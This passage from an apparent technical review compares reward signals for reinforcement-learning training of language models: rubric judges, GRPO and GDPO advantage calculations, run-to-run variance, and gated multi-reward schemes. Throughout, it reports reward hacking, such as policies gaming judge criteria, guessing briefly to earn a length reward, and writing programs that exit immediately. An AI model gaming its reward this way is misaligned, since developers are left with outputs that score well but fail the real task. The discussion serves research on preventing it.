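| Correct step, right final answer | +1 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Arithmetic error, right final answer | +1 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
| Correct step, wrong final answer | −1 | +0.58 | −0.42 |

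The trainer now discourages the arithmetic error even though the final answer was right. It still discourages the correct step in a failed attempt, but less than before.

This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 68.96% with *Rubrics as Rewards* to 72.53%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 73.06% to 75.81%. Looping fell to 26.5%, and the number of self-correcting phrases fell to 14.8. One likely reason is that a step gets no reward unless another attempt has a judged step with the same number, which reduces the incentive to add steps.

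When Xie and colleagues removed the comparison between attempts, average accuracy fell sharply to 56.76%, and the model wrote its solutions as a single step. Without the comparison, criteria that every attempt meets still influence the policy's training, even though they don't help identify which attempt is better.

Keeping the two parts separate prevents the judge's errors from affecting the comparison of final answers, but a step that games the judge's criteria can still score higher than the corresponding step in other attempts. Xie and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they claim that no attempt can now raise its overall advantage by gaming the criteria.

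### Verdicts that change between calls

A judge comparing two answers may change its choice if it is asked again or if the answers are swapped. To address the effect of order, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the judge compare each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference response twice, once in each order. The reward is 1 if the judge picks the policy's answer both times, 0.5 if it does so once, and 0 if it never does. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every answer 0.5, which would cause no update rather than a misleading one.

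Taking a majority of five verdicts raised the judge's average score across benchmarks from 74.8 to 76.2. If errors were independent from call to call, a judge with 75% accuracy would reach about 90% with five votes. The much smaller gain suggests that most errors recur, so voting can't remove them.

Xu and colleagues try to correct recurring errors by training the judge, along with a second model that writes the criteria. Their method, Rubric-ARM, uses pairs of answers for which the preferred one is known:

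1. The writer produces a criteria list for each prompt.
2. The judge trains on these fixed lists. It earns a reward for choosing the preferred answer, and another for addressing every criterion in the right format.
3. The writer trains while the judge stays fixed. It earns a reward if its list leads the judge to the preferred answer.
4. The cycle repeats.

Training the judge first gives the writer a more reliable signal. Training the writer first lowered the average score from 74.8 to 72.4. An earlier system that trained the two models separately scored 70.1.

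In one test, the prompt discusses the horrors of war and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One answer discusses armed conflict, and the other explains that a thumb war is a harmless game. A competing judge chose the answer about armed conflict, calling it accurate and detailed. The first item on Rubric-ARM's list required the answer to address thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly.

GRPO training with Rubric-ARM also improved a policy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 55.4 on three benchmarks after this training, compared with 52.3 after training with another reward model and 46.8 before training. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, its win rate rose by 22.7 points, but by only 8.6 when corrected for length, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. The method reduced the judge's errors, but probably not its bias toward longer answers.

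### How much a person can check

If a reward model gives an explanation a score of 1.2, a developer can compare that with other scores but can't see what produced it. A score of 0.63 from a criteria list is easier to examine. In the bicarbonate example, 0.63 means that the judge found the right dose and an explanation but no calculation, and a doctor could check each verdict against the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues could classify thousands of errors, and notice that most of the weight went to criteria that rewarded mentions, only because they could read the criteria and verdicts.

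A program can also check some of the criteria on a list. In the data Yu and colleagues used to train their scorer, a program could check 61% of the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a program's pass-or-fail check is a special case of such a list, with only one criterion.

The rest is still a learned reward. Language models wrote most of the lists in these studies and judged whether answers met them. Rubric-ARM's two models learned from the same kind of preference data as a Bradley-Terry model, so they can pick up the same biases. The model that writes the criteria is rewarded whenever the judge picks the preferred answer, even if the deciding criterion had little to do with quality.

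In the most successful method in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge reads the criteria but returns only an overall score, so nobody can see which criteria the answer met. Judging each criterion separately and adding up the results makes errors easier to find, but the policies trained this way scored somewhat lower in Gunjal and colleagues' tests.

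## Training stability compared, and runs that mix scorers

A rising reward curve doesn't show that training is stable. The slide-making model's reward kept rising after it had stopped producing presentations. To compare scorers, it helps to break stability into five things that a developer can measure:

- variation between seeds, or how much the result changes when the same training runs again with different random numbers;
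- the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same score, so that the policy learns nothing;
- loss of diversity, when the policy's outputs become more and more alike;
- the gap between the training score and an independent measure of quality;
- drift of the scorer, when a score of 0.6 late in training no longer means what it meant at the start.

### How much results vary between runs

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a policy three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithful reasoning, then measured how strongly the policy's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. A single run of each version could have made either reward look better.

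Results on other tasks vary less between runs than in the WebShop experiments, where plain GRPO had a standard deviation of 5.9. In *MLToolBench* (2026), where agents do machine learning work, three runs with outcome rewards reached success rates of 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1.0 points. Three runs in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) had a standard deviation of 0.32 points, but each result was an average over 14 benchmarks, which reduces noise.

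If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the true gain from a better reward, the number of runs of each method needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain (at the usual 5% significance level) is roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 100. Most comparisons of scorers use only one run per scorer, so a small difference is weak evidence that one scorer is better.

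### The evidence for each kind of scorer

| | Program check | Reward model | Criteria list with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variation between seeds** | 0.3 to 5.9 points with outcome rewards, on different tasks | No comparable measurement | No comparable measurement |
| **Groups with equal scores** | Common with pass or fail (44% of groups of eight, calculated for Big-Math), fewer with partial credit | Exact ties are rare, but nearly equal scores amplify noise | Fewer at first, more once every answer meets the criteria |
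| **Loss of diversity** | Seen in AppWorld without a penalty for drift | No direct comparison | No direct comparison |
| **Gap between score and quality** | Small with MBPP's incomplete tests, almost total when a checker read only two digits | Grows when training continues too long | Large with a weak judge, smaller with a strong one |
| **Drift of the scorer** | None if the software and tests stay fixed | Weights stay fixed, but accuracy can fall as the policy's answers change | The same problem, and the judge itself may change |

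No study measures all five for all three scorers on one task. Evidence on diversity is especially limited, and diversity can fall for reasons unrelated to the reward. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes a component that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. When this component could make different selections from the same input, performance collapsed within a few training steps and outputs became much less varied. A deterministic version fixed the problem.

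Drift is easiest to overlook with criteria lists, because the text of the criteria stays the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the criteria fixed, changed only the judge, and found a meaningful difference in the trained policy. Updating the judge halfway through a run can therefore matter too. Periodically regrading a fixed set of old answers would reveal such a change, but not new grading errors on the policy's latest answers. Detecting those requires a second grader that training never uses, such as the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used.

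### Real tests and tests written by models

Wang and Ammanabrolu compared scorers directly on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 90 tasks and tested it on 25 others:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 4% |
| 1 if every real test passes, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Share of real tests passed | 22% |
| CodeRM-8B as judge | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 9.3% |

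Each of the two judges writes its own tests for the task and uses them to evaluate the policy's progress, rather than reading the code and giving an opinion. A judge's mistakes are therefore wrong or missing tests.

Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend real tests over scores from models, but the table supports this only when the real tests give partial credit. With pass-or-fail scoring, the real tests did worse than either judge, presumably because the policy almost never passed them all, so most groups produced no update. Switching the real tests from pass-or-fail to partial credit added 17.8 points, and switching from GPT-4.1's partial credit to that of the real tests added 12.7.

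Both gaps are uncertain. With 25 tasks, a success rate of 22% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The measure is also ambiguous, because Wang and Ammanabrolu call these figures success rates but say elsewhere that they report the share of tests passed on SWE-Gym. If the figures are shares of tests passed, the winning policy trained on the same measure that they used to test it. The limit on an attempt's length mattered as much as the reward. GRPO reached 3% with ten tool calls and a short text limit, compared with 22% with 40 calls and twice as much text.

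### A list of mistakes against an answer key

A criteria list came much closer to a program check in mathematics. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, wrote criteria that describe mistakes. They collected 200 wrong solutions from the model they were about to train, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described what had gone wrong in each. During training, a smaller model, Amazon Nova Lite, judged each new solution in two steps:

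1. It chose the keywords that fitted the solution.
2. It checked the solution for the mistakes listed under those keywords. A single match gave a score of 0, and no matches gave a score of 1.

The judge didn't see the correct answer. Weir and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 1,400 competition problems and tested it on 340:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5.5% |
| Judge without a list | 10.5% |
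| Judge with the list of mistakes | 15.2% |
| Program that checks the answer | 16.1% |

The last two differ by three problems. The list needed known answers for only a few hundred problems, so the result is encouraging for fields where answers are hard to obtain.

Weir and colleagues tested the model every ten steps and reported the best result, which hides any later decline and favours runs that fluctuate. Their result therefore isn't evidence that the list trains as stably as the program. The list also worked best with an added penalty for very short solutions. Without the penalty, a policy can avoid mistakes by writing less, which gives the judge fewer steps to object to.

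On SWE-bench, where running the real tests during training took too many resources, the list raised the share of patches that ran without errors to 20%, from 2.5% with the plain judge. Only two of the 80 tasks (2.5%) were repaired correctly.

Yu and colleagues provide better evidence on stability over time. They trained models for 1,000 steps on questions about images, scoring responses either by checking the final answer or by using a list of criteria, and saved each model every 100 steps. On many benchmarks, the model trained on final answers improved early and then levelled off or got worse, while the model trained with criteria kept its gains for longer and had slightly higher best average scores.

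This result suggests that checking several parts of an answer can be more stable than checking only the last line. It doesn't show that judges are better than programs, because a program checked many of the criteria. Scores still fluctuated from one saved model to the next.

### What developers use

To train its R1 model to reason, DeepSeek scored answers with rules instead of learned reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a score assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues, because the policy may find shortcuts. DeepSeek therefore had no good way to scale up training on tasks without a reliable scorer. It did use preference-based rewards in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

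Developers in 2026 mix scorers more freely. *GLM-5* describes different combinations for different work:

- For mathematics, science and programming, a judge model or another evaluation system chosen for the type of problem gives a score of 0 or 1.
- For software engineering, terminal work and search, the model trains in environments whose results can be verified, including more than 10,000 for software engineering.
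- For general conversation, training combines rules, reward models that output a number, and generative reward models, which write an evaluation.

According to *GLM-5*, reward models give scores with little variance but are easier to exploit, while generative reward models are harder to exploit but noisier. This tradeoff is a plausible reason to combine them, though the paper presents it as a general observation, not an experimental result.

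*AgentOmnia* (2026) uses software that sends each attempt to a program check, a criteria list or both, depending on the task. It converts the results to 0 or 1, so its criteria lists no longer give partial credit. It also warns against choosing a reward model by its average error. Suppose two attempts deserve scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A model that scores them 0.7 and 0.6 has an average error of 0.2 but ranks them correctly. One that scores them 0.84 and 0.86 has an average error of 0.06 but ranks the worse attempt higher, so GRPO would reinforce it.

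Programs remain the first choice for scoring where they work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to make a task verifiable whenever they can, but adds that such rewards are hard to game only when the check matches the real goal.

### Different results, same sum

Once a run has several scores, the trainer has to combine them. The usual method is to add them up, which can hide what each attempt did well. Suppose the shop assistant gets one point for a correct exchange and one for a correctly formatted final message:

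| Attempt | Exchange | Format | Sum | GRPO advantage | Normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO reinforces the correct exchange and the neatly formatted failures equally. A trainer can avoid this if the environment returns each score separately, as NVIDIA recommends.

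The last column shows the approach of Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalizes each kind of score within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \frac{c_i - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{standard deviation}(c)} + \frac{f_i - \text{mean}(f)}{\text{standard deviation}(f)}$$

$c_i$ is the score for the exchange and $f_i$ is the score for the format. For attempt 1, the exchange contributes +1.73 and the format −1, for a total of +0.73. GDPO then normalizes these totals across the whole batch, so adding more kinds of score doesn't make the updates larger.

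GDPO also gives the better of two attempts twice as much advantage for leading on both scores as for leading on only one. GRPO gives it the same advantage whether it leads by one point or two.

But GDPO doesn't take into account that the exchange matters more. Attempt 1 comes out ahead because a correct exchange is rarer in this group than a correct format. If the two columns of scores were swapped, a well-formatted failure would get +0.73 and the correct exchanges only +0.42.

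GDPO also cannot separate every tie. With equal weights, it gives zero advantage to each of three attempts that score 1, 1, 0 on one measure and 0, 0, 1 on the other, although Liu and colleagues use this example and say the advantages would be nonzero. Each attempt's two scores add up to 1, so after normalization one is the negative of the other, and they cancel.

### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. They also trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens:

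| | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calls, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME mathematics, answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

The figures for tool calls are averages over five runs, which makes them more convincing than most. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO did not work as well as GDPO. Accuracy was 29.3%, about the same as with GRPO, but the model never learned the format.

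In mathematics, GRPO and GDPO both reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. With GRPO, correctness recovered somewhat but declined again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers grew longer. With GDPO, correctness continued to improve. This is direct evidence that how a trainer combines scores can affect stability.

Still, GDPO only brought the model back to roughly its original accuracy on AIME. The model's answers were much shorter, which is useful, but the length reward seems to have offset any accuracy the correctness reward could have added.

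Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, slightly above the untrained model's 55.4%. It also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Normalizing scores separately is also risky when one of them represents a rule the policy must never break. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on caregiving agents, points out that GDPO treats safety as one score among five. An unsafe attempt with a goal score of 8 could therefore get a higher advantage than a safe one with a goal score of 5.

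### Why the easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) shows that adding a reasonable second reward can ruin training on the first. Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and one for a brief answer. A bare guess is always brief and is right 10% of the time, so it earns 1.1 points on average. A careful solution is right 91% of the time but brief only 10% of the time, so it earns 1.01 on average, and training will favour guessing.

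Li and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model whenever the policy can earn the easier score more reliably and the rule for combining scores treats the two alike. It happens even if the policy starts out favouring careful solutions and neither score contains an error.

With brevity weighted at 0.1, the careful solution averages 0.83 and the guess 0.19, but training can still reward brief failures because GRPO compares attempts at one problem at a time. If all four attempts at a hard problem are wrong and one is brief, the scores are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the brief failure gets +1.73, just as a lone correct answer would. The small weight therefore has no effect in groups where every attempt is wrong, which is where the policy most needs to learn something other than brevity.

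Li and colleagues' defence, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives the second reward only to attempts that earn the main one. With their settings, the three ways of combining the scores compare as follows:

| Answer | Weighted sum (0.9 and 0.1) | Both required | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and brief | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and brief | 1 | 1 | 1 |

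They tested these rules on mathematics problems with two different second rewards. One was for answers under 200 tokens. The other was a deliberately flawed reward for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one. The results are the share of new problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts:

| Training | Brevity, Qwen3-4B | Negative answers, Qwen3-4B | Negative answers, Qwen3-1.7B |
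|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 7.6% | 14.0% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Weighted sum (0.9 and 0.1) | 21.3% | 61.6% | 4.0% |
| Both required | 21.9% | 5.1% | 38.7% |
| Each score normalized separately | 21.7% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gate | 58.1% | 63.2% | 49.4% |

In the four failed brevity runs, the answers averaged nine tokens, only enough for a guess. With the gate, they averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 after training on correctness alone, but scored about five points lower.

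The weighted sum protected the larger model from the flawed reward but not the smaller one. On the smaller model, weights from 0.1 to 0.5 all eventually led to almost nothing but negative answers, and lower weights only delayed this. Requiring both scores failed because a correct but long solution earned no reward, so the policy couldn't learn to solve a problem first and shorten the solution later.

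Li and colleagues found that normalizing each score separately did no better than adding them. This may not contradict the results for GDPO, because the method they tested, MO-GRPO, lacks GDPO's normalization across the batch. Their length limit was also far stricter. It was 200 tokens, less than the average solution needed after training on correctness alone, while the 4,000 tokens allowed in the GDPO tests left plenty of room for reasoning.

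The same thing happened with programs. Li and colleagues added a reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The smaller model learned to write programs that exited immediately, and it solved none of the problems. With the gate, it solved 33.5%, about the same as when it was rewarded for correctness alone.

### Choosing the gate

Developers usually know which score matters most. When they don't, Li and colleagues suggest training the policy briefly on each score alone and measuring how far it moves from the original model. The score that moves it least becomes the gate, because exploiting a weak reward tends to require strange behaviour that the original model almost never shows. In their experiments, this method always selected correctness. It requires an extra training run for each score, and they acknowledge that a small movement doesn't prove that a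 score reflects the real goal.

In the shop, the database check could serve as the gate, and a judge could then as much as double the reward for a clear explanation. If all four exchanges in a group were wrong, a weighted sum of the two scores would still reinforce the one with the clearest explanation. The gate would give all four a reward of zero and leave the policy unchanged.

That protection has a drawback on difficult tasks, where most groups may contain no successes. For those tasks, partial credit from the program itself is probably a better signal than a judge's opinion, as it was on SWE-Gym.

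On easy tasks, all four exchanges may be correct, so only the judge's ratings differ. A policy that nearly always succeeds is therefore training mostly on the judge's preferences, including any for long answers. The gate still limits the damage, because wrong exchanges earn no reward. But if the check accepts a wrong exchange, that exchange earns the judge's bonus too.

Another option is to keep the judge's score out of the reward. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for software repair by using a criteria-based model to filter the attempts that the policy learns from. Tests still determine whether a repair works, and the criteria help distinguish good intermediate behaviour from bad, which the tests don't measure.
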